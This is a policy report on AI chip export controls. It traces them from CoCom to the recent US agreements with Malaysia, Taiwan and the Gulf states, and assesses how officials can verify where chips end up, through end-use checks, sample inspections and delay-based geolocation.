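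Physical security does little to control remote users. Tech Monitor reported that, around 1999, the Hong Kong Observatory had to keep its new Cray supercomputer behind glass, under 24-hour video surveillance, and bar one of its senior scientists from using it. These measures suited a single machine with a few known users. When officials debated selling a Cray to Israel for use over an open university network, the company argued that weapons designers would not risk exposing their work there. A US official replied that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*.

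The agreement between the United States and Japan came under strain as ordinary computers improved. In 1993 the United States decided on its own to raise the threshold for supercomputers from the 1991 level of 195 million operations per second to 2,000 million. Japan protested and raised its threshold only to 1,500 million (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). The higher threshold helped American companies that made powerful desktop machines, because the old one had begun to restrict their sales. An H100 performs more than 100,000 times as many 64-bit operations per second as the 1991 threshold allowed.

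### Why Wassenaar could not replace CoCom

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China.

Members share a control list but decide for themselves whether to license each export. They tell each other about some refusals, but nothing stops one member from selling what another has just refused to sell. Under CoCom, by contrast, an objection from one government was enough to stop a sale.

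CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement both required unanimity to add goods to their lists, but CoCom's members broadly agreed on which countries they were worried about. In Wassenaar, Russia can block a new control on chipmaking machines, and even an uncontroversial addition can take up to three years. Wassenaar's founding document says the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states, so members could not use it to restrict China openly. CSIS describes a workaround called "Wassenaar minus one", in which like-minded members try to adopt matching controls without Russia. Each member still has to put the controls into its own law.

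### The 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines

The United States restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, but it needed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Otherwise, Chinese factories could buy machines from ASML in the Netherlands or from Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan instead. Officials from the three countries reportedly reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish a text. The Netherlands and Japan presented the resulting rules as their own decisions and did not name China as the target.

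| Government | In force | Main coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | July 23, 2023 | 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching |
| Netherlands | September 1, 2023 | ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines and some deposition equipment |
| Netherlands | September 7, 2024 | Two older models of immersion lithography machine |
| Netherlands | April 1, 2025 | More measuring and inspection equipment |

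Chinese companies used the delay between the American and allied rules to stockpile immersion lithography machines. These machines use deep ultraviolet light and are a generation older than the extreme ultraviolet machines that the Netherlands has kept out of China since 2019. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has since used machines of that older generation to make advanced chips for Huawei. CoCom's decisions had applied to all its members at the same time, which left buyers less opportunity to stockpile.

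### Servicing the machines already in China

Dutch and Japanese companies may still service advanced machines in Chinese factories, while American companies may not, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The United States can forbid its citizens and companies to support advanced chipmaking in China, whatever equipment is involved. Its allies mostly control goods and have no equivalent rule for services. A ban would also be expensive, since servicing can bring in up to a quarter of a toolmaker's revenue.

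Some experts think chipmaking machines in China would stop working within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew support. ChinaTalk doubts the effect would be so large. Most of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese and could take jobs with the chip factories, and Chinese suppliers can make some of the parts. Lithography machines would be the hardest to keep running.

### How alignment can exempt a country from US rules

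In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chipmaking machines. One part covers certain advanced machines going to China, and another covers a wider range of equipment for particular Chinese companies on the Entity List. Under the second part, exporters must treat even one chip inside a machine as a warning sign that the rule applies, because nearly all chip factories use American tools. Without exemptions, the United States would have claimed authority over much of the world's trade in this equipment.

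The rule for advanced machines exempts exporters in a named group of countries, which includes Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. It also exempts exporters in any country that has adopted equivalent controls on the same machines. Neither exemption applies if the exporter's headquarters or parent company is in China.

Suppose a Japanese company wants to send a controlled etching machine from Japan to Shanghai. It needs a Japanese license but not an American one. If its subsidiary in Singapore ships the same machine, the subsidiary may need an American license as well, because Singapore is not among the exempt countries. Singapore could remove that requirement by adopting equivalent controls.

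Aligning export controls spares an ally's companies from dealing with a foreign regulator. The United States offered neutral countries similar licensing benefits in the 1980s.

The United States exempts the named countries even if they do not match every US control. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the exemption by noting that these countries belong to arrangements such as Wassenaar and have the legal authority to control the most important machines. They may not have used that authority fully. The United States thus gave up some of its leverage over Japan and the Netherlands before they had agreed to stop servicing machines in China. Some members of Congress want to use that leverage again. The proposed MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match US controls before the United States imposed its own.

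### Do informal arrangements work when suppliers are few?

Two or three governments can negotiate an understanding more easily than 42 can, and each can more easily notice if another breaks it. The evidence suggests that having few suppliers is necessary for controls to last, but not sufficient. Supercomputer controls held while only the United States and Japan made the machines, then weakened as buyers found other ways to get the same performance. Controls on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines have held for seven years, with one company making the machines and one government licensing them.

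But few companies could make the milling machines that Toshiba sold, and the understanding not to sell them still failed. Each large sale was valuable, and once Toshiba Machine knew that French companies were selling, it had little reason to keep refusing. Similarly, only a few companies service advanced chipmaking machines, but their governments have not agreed on a ban.

How much states stand to lose by cooperating probably matters as much as the number of suppliers. CoCom's members gave up little trade, and most of them had Soviet forces nearby. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals that their industries need. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China.

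New AI chips come from few suppliers, so an understanding among producers could restrict direct sales to China without a treaty. It would do much less to control chips already in Malaysia or Singapore. CoCom had the same difficulty with countries outside it. The National Academies panel advised the United States to offer such countries better licensing terms and a shorter list of controlled goods, and expected that many would not cooperate without these incentives.

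## What do recent bilateral agreements require?

Since 2025 the US government has offered other countries lower tariffs and AI chips, as well as easier licensing, in return for help with its export controls. Malaysia and Taiwan signed trade agreements in which they promised to align their export controls with American ones in return for tariff cuts. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia gained access to advanced chips subject to security conditions. Japan, South Korea and several other countries signed statements of intent, which contain few specific obligations. The two trade agreements would require the most, but neither appears to be in force.

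### The agreement with Malaysia

President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on October 26, 2025. Tariffs take up most of its 482 pages. The United States would charge an extra 19 percent on most Malaysian goods, down from the 24 percent it first announced, and nothing extra on 1,711 types of product. Those products made up about 12 percent of Malaysia's exports to the United States in 2024, according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026).

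The export control duties are in Article 5.2. In a trade agreement, "shall" normally creates a duty, while "intends" and "may" leave a party free to decide. In the text from the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), every "shall" in Article 5.2 applies to Malaysia. The first paragraph requires it to do three things "through its domestic regulatory process":

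- cooperate with the United States, through existing multilateral export control groups, in regulating trade in sensitive technology;
- align with all the unilateral export controls that the United States has in force;
- ensure that Malaysian companies do not "backfill" or undermine those controls, for example by selling what American companies may not.

The second duty matters most for AI chips, because the US chip controls are unilateral. To meet it, Malaysia would have to require permits for ordinary commercial sales to China, which its July 2025 directive does not clearly do. It is also unclear whether "in force" in the article means on the day of signature or at any later time. If it includes later rules, Malaysia promised to follow rules it had not yet seen, including the US rule of November 2026 on rented chips.

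Malaysia's promise about blacklisted organizations is weaker. It must cooperate "with a view to" restricting its nationals' dealings with organizations on the Entity List and on US Treasury sanctions lists, within the limits of its own law. Holding serious talks would arguably be enough, even if no restriction followed. The main text does not define "nationals", so a Chinese-owned reseller in Penang might argue that the clause does not cover it. Malaysia must also "explore" a system for screening foreign investment, but does not have to adopt one.

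In return, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could then license more chip exports to Malaysia, but the agreement does not require it to.

Article 5.1 has attracted more public attention, although it concerns imports. It applies when the United States restricts imports from a third country, considers the restriction relevant to its economic or national security, and notifies Malaysia. Malaysia must then adopt a measure of equivalent effect, or agree on a timetable with the United States, "to address a shared economic or national security concern". If the United States banned imports of Chinese-made servers, for example, it could ask Malaysia to restrict them too, but it could not use this article to make Malaysia block exports of Nvidia servers to China.

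The main text does not let US officials inspect Malaysian data centers, require Malaysia to record chip imports, or set a deadline for new export rules. Malaysia does promise to combat transshipment, but only where traders use it to avoid US import duties. Malaysia could use import licenses to record who brings the chips in, but Article 2.1 forbids it to restrict US goods through import licensing and allows discretionary licenses only where they serve some underlying measure. A license that officials grant to every applicant would probably be acceptable, since it would collect information without blocking imports.

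The agreement provides no court or arbitration panel. A government that thinks the other has broken a promise may act under its own law, after seeking consultations "when practicable". Either can leave with 180 days' written notice. The United States may also terminate the agreement and restore its original tariff if Malaysia signs a trade deal with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" and consultations fail.

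Tariffs are a poorly targeted penalty for chip smuggling. Suppose a reseller in Johor ships servers to Shenzhen and Malaysia does nothing. The United States could respond by raising tariffs on Malaysian rubber gloves. That would give the Malaysian government a reason to act against the next reseller, but the first one would keep its profit, and the glove makers would be penalized for a sale they had nothing to do with.

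### The objection over Malaysia's sovereignty

Many Malaysians objected that their country, which is officially neutral between the United States and China, had agreed to follow American policy. *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II* (Yin, 2025), written for the Malaysian think tank Khazanah Research Institute, makes this case in detail, focusing on the word "shared" in Article 5.1. Malaysia could refuse to copy a US restriction because it did not share the concern, but Yin thinks it would then have to persuade the United States of this. US officials could cite records of the negotiations, or a defense memorandum that the two countries signed soon afterwards, and as a last step threaten to end the agreement. Yin argues that without a neutral body to settle the dispute, the outcome would depend largely on Washington.

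Yin also warns that Malaysia could face risks if it complies with the agreement's requirement to act against certain "unfair practices" by foreign-owned companies on its territory. The companies' home governments could retaliate, or bring a case under the WTO's alternative appeal arrangement, which Malaysia and China have both joined. The companies might also sue under one of Malaysia's more than 70 investment agreements. A strict chip control aimed at Chinese-owned data centers could expose Malaysia to the same risks.

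Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) replied in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) that Article 5.1 does not force Malaysia to follow US sanctions, because the two governments must first discuss any measure and Malaysia has to act only where its own interests are at stake. On Article 5.2, it said that Malaysia had agreed only to cooperate on "sensitive" technology, subject to Malaysian law. It added that Malaysia had not needed to amend any law to sign, and that refusing would have left exporters facing tariffs of 24 percent or more.

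The ministry's account of Article 5.2 leaves out the duty to align with all unilateral US controls, which is the hardest part to reconcile with neutrality. Its account of Article 5.1 also understates Malaysia's duty, which the text does not make conditional on prior talks. But the ministry is right that Malaysia would carry out the promises through its own officials and laws. The United States could not enforce the agreement inside Malaysia. It could only penalize Malaysia for failing to enforce it, and the size of the penalty depended on the tariffs.

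### The agreement with Taiwan

The United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations, so their representative offices signed the second agreement on February 12, 2026. The American Institute in Taiwan signed for the United States. Taiwan's duties are much more specific about chips, as the table shows.

| Subject | Malaysia's promise | Taiwan's promise |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Align with all unilateral controls in force | Align with controls in force, particularly the foreign direct product rule on semiconductors |
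| Diversion of chips | No separate duty | Issue further rules to stop advanced chips and computing equipment reaching "covered nations" |
| Enforcement | No separate duty | Establish effective administrative and criminal enforcement against export violations and smuggling |
| New legal powers | No separate duty | Initiate reforms to allow a catch-all for national security and controls on intangible technology |
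| US blacklists | Cooperate, with a view to restrictions | Cooperate and consult regularly, with a view to restrictions |
| Foreign investment | Explore screening of inbound investment | Maintain reviews of inbound and outbound investment |

The term "covered nations" comes from a US defense procurement law and means China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It makes Taiwan's duty on diversion much clearer than Malaysia's, because Taiwan cannot argue about whether China is a concern or whether a particular Chinese buyer has military links. Taiwan still has to decide which products to control and what penalties to set.

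Some of the promises are weaker than they look. Taiwan must "initiate" reforms to its export control laws, but its legislature might reject them. The agreement sets no deadline for these reforms, though it gives Taiwan six months to start accepting medical devices that US regulators have approved. Taiwan must also copy American import restrictions, but only for imports from places that both sides have agreed on, and only in accordance with Taiwanese law.

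The Taiwan agreement comes closer than Malaysia's to providing a way to check compliance. It reaffirms obligations on customs cooperation, confidential information and compliance visits from a trade agreement in force since December 2024. Those provisions could help investigators where a trader has also lied to customs. However, they do not give a general right to search Taiwanese warehouses for chips, and the new agreement mentions them mainly in connection with evading import duties.

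The remedy is the same as in Malaysia's agreement, and either side can leave with six months' notice. The United States may also terminate the agreement and restore its tariff if Taiwan signs a free trade, preferential economic or digital trade agreement with a covered nation. Global Taiwan Institute's *What's In the New US-Taiwan "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade"?* (2026) notes that this provision applies to new agreements, so Taiwan's 2010 economic agreement with China should not trigger it.

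Taiwan's planned controls on AI servers would carry out some of these promises before they bind it.

### What happened when the emergency tariffs fell

Both agreements relied on the IEEPA tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down on February 20, 2026, eight days after the Taiwan agreement was signed. Within hours, Trump announced a temporary 10 percent global tariff under a different law (Wester and Snedden, 2026).

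After the ruling, Malaysia's agreement seemed pointless, because countries paid a 10 percent tariff whether or not they had signed one. The New Indian Express' *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling* explains that this removed the advantage Malaysia had gained through its concessions. The ruling also left the United States unable to use the clauses that let it restore the original tariffs, because the president no longer had the power to impose them under IEEPA.

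On March 15, Malaysian trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told reporters that the agreement was "null and void", according to Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026). Four days later, The Nation Thailand described the agreement's status as less clear, because Malaysia had reportedly received no formal notice from Washington and was waiting to see what the US would do next.

The agreement was to take effect 60 days after the two governments notified each other in writing that they had completed their legal procedures. There is no sign that they ever exchanged these notices. Termination requires written notice, so a minister's remark would not be enough, but a government does not need to terminate an agreement that never took effect. Article 5.2 therefore probably does not currently bind Malaysia.

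Some of the agreement's other promises have resurfaced. In July 2026, Malaysiakini's *Forced labour* (2026) reported that Malaysia had two years to meet its trade commitments to the United States on forced labor, the same period as in the agreement. *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) links the country's 10 percent tariff to those promised reforms. Malaysia may also revive its export control promises, but it has not clearly done so.

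Taiwan's agreement is also not in force, though its government still supports it. It needs the approval of the legislature, where opposition parties hold a majority. *Legislature may start trade pact review on March 12* reports that the government may have to renegotiate if legislators reject or amend the agreement (Chung and Ho, 2026). Before the ruling, the government planned to submit it together with a January 2026 investment memorandum, Focus Taiwan reported. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun now says the government will submit both once the United States has settled its new tariffs, and that the two sides agree they need not sign again, according to UDN's *301關稅15%不疊加、ART與台積電 政院關鍵問答一次看*.

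The new tariffs rest on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to respond to unreasonable or discriminatory foreign practices that burden its trade. The US Trade Representative opened two sets of investigations in March 2026. One, on forced labor, led to tariffs on July 24. The other, on excess industrial capacity, produced proposed rates on November 25:

- 15 percent for Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the EU;
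- 18 percent for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Cambodia and Bangladesh;
- 20 percent for China and Singapore;
- 25 percent for India;
- 35 percent for Vietnam.

The 15 percent rates include the ordinary US import duty, while the others are added to it. For Taiwan, this would restore the terms of the February agreement. Malaysia's 18 percent rate is close to the 19 percent it negotiated in 2025. These rates are not final. The Trade Representative is taking comments until January 5, 2027, and will hold hearings starting January 25.

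Replacing the emergency tariffs has therefore taken most of a year. In January 2026, when Trump could still use them, he raised the tariff on South Korean goods from 15 to 25 percent because the country's parliament had been slow to ratify a trade deal, Chung and Ho report. Under Section 301, investigators would first have to find a practice that burdens US trade, and it is not obvious that failing to stop chips from leaving for China would qualify.

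US officials could quietly include chip enforcement in the tariff talks, even though the Section 301 investigation is about industrial capacity. The proposed tariff rates come with higher alternatives for countries whose commitments do not satisfy the US Trade Representative. UDN's *美產能過剩301稅率15％不疊加 政院：並非最終稅率* reports that Taiwan's higher rate is 25 percent. In NOWnews' *台美301稅率將拍板！學者：關稅結構趨向完整 但有三大不確定性*, the economist 劉大年 counts that rate among the main remaining risks for Taiwan.

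The United States has kept more leverage over Taiwan than over Malaysia. Semiconductors and other information technology make up more than 70 percent of Taiwan's exports to the United States. These goods fall under a separate national security tariff law, which the Supreme Court ruling did not affect. Taiwan has negotiated favorable treatment for them in the investment memorandum, but the United States has not yet announced its semiconductor tariff, so Taiwan has a strong reason to keep its promises about chips.

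### Chips for the Gulf on security conditions

The United States can also use access to AI chips as leverage in negotiations. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to build some of the world's largest AI data centers, and the Commerce Department's license requirement lets it decide how many chips go there, who receives them and on what conditions.

During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and a planned 5-gigawatt data center campus. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, would build the campus, and American companies would operate much of the computing. The UAE promised to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology. It also promised to invest in data centers in the United States at least as large as those at home. Reuters reported that a preliminary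 agreement allowed the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies.

The Commerce Department approved far smaller quantities in 2025. Microsoft announced in November that it had received licenses for chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, or about 19,000 H100s by total processing performance. Later that month, the department authorized sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Saudi Arabia had just signed its own AI partnership with the United States.

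If a GB300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, each of those two approvals covered nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents. Together they came to less than 1 percent of the AI computing power that companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. G42's share was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that Reuters had reported for it. Approving chips in batches lets US officials see how a buyer handles one delivery before they license the next.

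G42 was a controversial buyer because of its past ties to Chinese companies. In January 2024, the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments and was removing Huawei equipment. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which the two companies negotiated in consultation with the US and UAE governments. G42 accepted security rules on who could use the technology and how to protect the equipment, which Microsoft could enforce as a private contract.

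G42 has a compliance system for the chips it buys directly, called the Regulated Technology Environment, which is meant to keep US hardware behind separate physical, network and customer controls. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to its approvals for G42 and Humain but did not publish them in detail, so outsiders cannot tell how often inspectors may visit, whether they can check serial numbers, or how much the companies must reveal about their customers.

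Inspectors would at least have an easier job in the Gulf than in Malaysia. 35,000 chips would fill fewer than 500 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which one large building could hold. The buyers are also well known and hope to order more chips for many years.

If a buyer breaks the conditions, the Commerce Department can refuse the next license, revoke an existing one or add the company to the Entity List. These penalties would not recover chips already in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, so the threat weakens as a buyer gets more of the chips it wants.

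American officials may also fail to enforce the security conditions. The first approvals for the UAE came several months after the May announcement, and press reports attributed the delay partly to American demands that the UAE first firm up its investments in the United States. The delay showed that the Commerce Department could withhold chips, but an official who wants the investment and the chip sales that come with it has a reason to overlook a security problem. Because the detailed conditions are secret, outsiders would struggle to notice if an official did so.

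### Statements of intent

The less binding documents include the October 2025 technology memoranda with Japan and South Korea and the San Francisco Declaration of November 15, 2026. Such documents describe what governments intend to do together, usually without imposing legal duties or penalties.

The United States signed memorandums called Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan on October 28, 2025, and with South Korea a day later. They cover joint work on AI, quantum computing, fusion energy and other research, and they encourage the partners to sell complete AI systems, from chips to applications, to other countries. Protecting sensitive technology is also a shared aim, but neither memorandum requires a government to license particular chips, open warehouses to inspectors or prosecute smugglers.

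That probably makes little difference for Japan in the short run, because Japan already controls some advanced chips under its own law. The memoranda may be more useful as a way for officials to raise a suspicious shipment or compare planned rules. Korean and Japanese companies that hope to sell AI systems alongside American ones also have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with US regulators.

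Pax Silica is a wider American initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centers. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its declaration in December 2025. Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, took part in the first meeting without signing.

The signatories agree, in general terms, to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from undue access or control by countries of concern. They do not name those countries or define "undue". They have no common control list and, unlike CoCom's members, cannot veto one another's exports. Singapore signed the declaration but still declines to enforce American export controls. If it found a shipment of smuggled servers, the declaration does not specify whether it should seize them, share the invoices with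 Washington or let them go.

Vague terms like these make it easier for countries to join. Singapore could make a general promise and then help with particular inspections, but it could hardly have accepted a duty like Malaysia's to align with every unilateral US control. The table compares what a government could rely on under each arrangement if it suspected that chips had been diverted.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Specific duties on chips | Verification | Incentive | Ease of exit |
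|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Malaysia trade agreement | Signed; apparently never in force | Align with all unilateral US controls; prevent backfilling | None in the main text | Lower tariffs, though the original legal basis is gone | 180 days' notice once in force |
| US–Taiwan trade agreement | Signed; awaiting legislative approval | Prevent diversion to China; align with the foreign direct product rule; prosecute violations | Consultations, and customs visits under an earlier agreement | Lower tariffs, with semiconductor rates still to come | Six months' notice once in force |
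| UAE and Saudi chip approvals | Binding license conditions, alongside looser promises between governments | Security and reporting rules for approved buyers | Reports from buyers; details unpublished | Continued access to chips | Easy for a buyer that needs no more chips |
| Japan and South Korea memoranda | Not binding | None | None | Joint research and AI exports | Easy |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Not binding | None; a general promise to protect technology | None | Investment and supply-chain cooperation | Easy |

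## How can states check where exported chips are?

The recent trade agreements give US officials no general right to enter foreign data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still relies mainly on end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer, but it has few officials to send. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls are designed as if governments could verify who uses a chip and how after it is sold, but provide no way to do so. Researchers have proposed cheaper methods, such as timing a chip's replies over a network. These can often confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is, but they are much worse at finding hidden chips.

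### How an end-use check works

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can check a buyer before it licenses a sale or after the goods arrive. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it did 1,786 of its 1,840 checks after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

Suppose an American company has shipped 100 servers to a data center in Malaysia. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes most of the steps that would follow:

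1. Selection. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports, and proposes the shipment for a check. Once a supervisor approves, the specialist asks the exporter for documents such as the invoice and waybill.
2. Consent. The specialist notifies the Malaysian government, the data center or both, and an officer arranges the visit through the US embassy. If Malaysia refuses, the officer cannot go in.
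3. Visit. The officer, usually one stationed in the region, goes to the data center and asks to see the servers.
4. Comparison. The officer compares the equipment with the shipping records. For chips, this ideally means matching serial numbers against a list from the exporter or manufacturer.
5. Result. The officer recommends a rating, and a supervisor decides. "Favorable" means the buyer is following the rules, "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check.
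6. Consequence. After an unfavorable result, the specialist opens an investigative lead and puts the company on an internal watch list, so that its future license applications get more scrutiny. After an unverified result, the company goes on the watch list, and the specialist can nominate it for the public Unverified List.

Officers made 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. They rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. An unverified result can mean that the buyer would not cooperate or that the officer could not find the buyer's office, so it may be as worrying as an unfavorable one.

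The auditors found problems with both target selection and follow-up. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and most of those interviewed did not know about or use BIS's guide to choosing targets. One specialist looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another looked at the past five years. Of the 94 companies with unverified results, 15 never went on the watch list and 23 went on it more than a year late. One company supposedly based in Hong Kong had no premises there and did not answer the request for a check. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

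Some approved end-use checks never took place. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed 642 checks approved between fiscal years 2020 and 2024 for exports to China and Hong Kong. It found 99 still open in the bureau's system, including 23 that no officer had carried out. The bureau's managers learned of this from the auditors. The bureau accepted the recommendations but disputed the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement.

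China can also delay a visit. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that he had not yet seen evidence of China blocking requests for extended periods, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. He agreed that a year's delay would be unreasonable. Even a few weeks' delay could give a company that has resold its servers time to get some of them back or find substitutes.

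### How many checks BIS can make

At the same hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said BIS had only 11 export control officers doing checks overseas. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had put the number at 12 in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). In his July 2026 testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) put it at 25, but he did not explain the increase or say whether BIS had filled all the posts.

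Officers stationed abroad made roughly 1,620 checks in fiscal year 2025, about 88 percent of the total. They worked across 73 countries and checked all kinds of controlled goods, not only chips. If there were 12 officers, each averaged about 135 checks, or between two and three a week. At that rate, 25 officers could make about 3,400 checks a year.

There are still very few checks compared with the volume of trade. In fiscal year 2024, BIS approved 174 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong. There were nearly 1.8 million such exports that year, or about 10,000 for every check. The export total appears to include goods that need no license, so the rate of checks for AI chips may be higher.

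BIS received $235 million for fiscal year 2026 and requested $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit's budget would grow from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669, and that the number of officials overseas would rise to 65. The bill summarized in the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give BIS $414.2 million.

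Congress has not yet approved the increase. A stopgap law keeps government spending largely at 2026 levels until December 11, and the Senate had passed none of the regular spending bills by late November, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). New officers would also need time to train and move abroad, so BIS is unlikely to have 65 in place soon.

### How many chips an inspector needs to check

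Inspectors at a data center with 10,000 chips have no time to read every serial number, so they check a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of the chips is missing. Each check then has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on a chip that is still there, and the probability that all *n* checks do so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have at least a 95 percent chance of finding one or more missing chips, the inspectors need:

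1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need to check 59 randomly chosen chips if 5 percent are missing, or 299 if 1 percent are missing. The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the missing share.

The number of checks needed depends little on the size of the site. At a data center with 100,000 chips, 299 checks would still be enough to detect a 1 percent loss. At one with 1,000 chips, about 258 would be enough, because inspectors do not check the same chip twice and soon cover a large part of the total.

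The calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of the chips that should be there and choose serial numbers from it at random. If they instead walk along the racks and read whichever labels they see, every chip they check will be present, no matter how many others are missing. Ideally the list would come from the manufacturer, since a data center that sold some of its chips could leave them off its own list.

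BIS may not have such a list. Its export filings record quantities, and in November 2026 the new chip rule abolished the program that required some foreign data centers to keep inventory logs, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS could still demand logs as a condition of individual licenses.

Inspectors also have to choose each chip independently, because a reseller would probably sell whole servers. Opening 38 eight-chip servers and reading all 304 serial numbers would be quicker, but if 1 percent of the servers are missing, a random sample of 38 has only about a 32 percent chance of including one of them. The inspectors would need to look for 299 different servers.

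Finally, the calculation assumes that inspectors can always tell whether the right chip is in place. A fake with a copied serial number can break this assumption. If inspectors never recognize the fakes, even checking every chip will not expose the fraud. If 5 percent of the chips are fakes and inspectors recognize one fake in ten, each check has only a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the fraud, and inspectors need 598 checks instead of 59 for the same chance of detecting it.

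There is a realistic risk that smugglers will replace exported chips with decoys. Many smugglers want to sell a whole shipment, and one honest check would expose them if the racks were empty, so they have a strong reason to leave decoys behind. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that dummy servers with copied labels stood in for the real ones.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the labels for signs of tampering and test whether the equipment works. A stronger test is to turn on the chip and authenticate it using the secret cryptographic key that each advanced AI chip contains and a dummy lacks. This takes longer than reading a label, so inspectors might use it only on a small part of the sample.

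### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also use its secret key to prove its identity over a network. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

Light travels through ordinary optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so:

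maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

If a chip's reply reaches the server 1 millisecond after the server sends a signal, the signal has traveled at most 200 kilometers in total, so the chip is within 100 kilometers of the server.

For example, a landmark server in Singapore could time replies from a chip that is supposed to be just across the border in Johor, Malaysia. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the chip replies in 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometers of Singapore and cannot be in Shenzhen. It could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia.

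A slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away, because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. A chip in Johor on a congested network might take 30 milliseconds to reply, and so might one in Shenzhen. The delay therefore sets a maximum distance but no minimum. Using several landmark servers narrows the area, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance of each one, but it does not give an exact position.

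The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a landmark server there could show that a chip is outside China only if the chip replied within about 1.4 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest placing many servers near countries where diversion is most likely.

Someone hiding a chip can easily slow its replies to a landmark server, but speeding them up is harder. If officials estimate distance from typical internet delays, a direct private cable can make a distant chip look closer. Estimates based on the maximum signal speed are harder to falsify, but that speed depends on the connection. Radio signals and light in hollow fibers travel at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a cautious official would treat a 1-millisecond reply as proof only that the chip is within 150 kilometers. An attacker could also take over the landmark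 server and tamper with its measurements, or steal the chip's key and have a computer near the server answer in its place.

A chip that does not reply to a delay check might be in China, but it might also be broken, switched off, still in its box or on a network with no outside connection. A smuggler will also keep a stolen chip from replying. Delay checks are therefore more useful for showing which authorized chips have stopped replying than for finding where they went. With a register of chips and owners, officials could ask the last known owner for an explanation and visit if the answer was poor.

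The cost would be small for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Researchers have already built a basic version for the H100.

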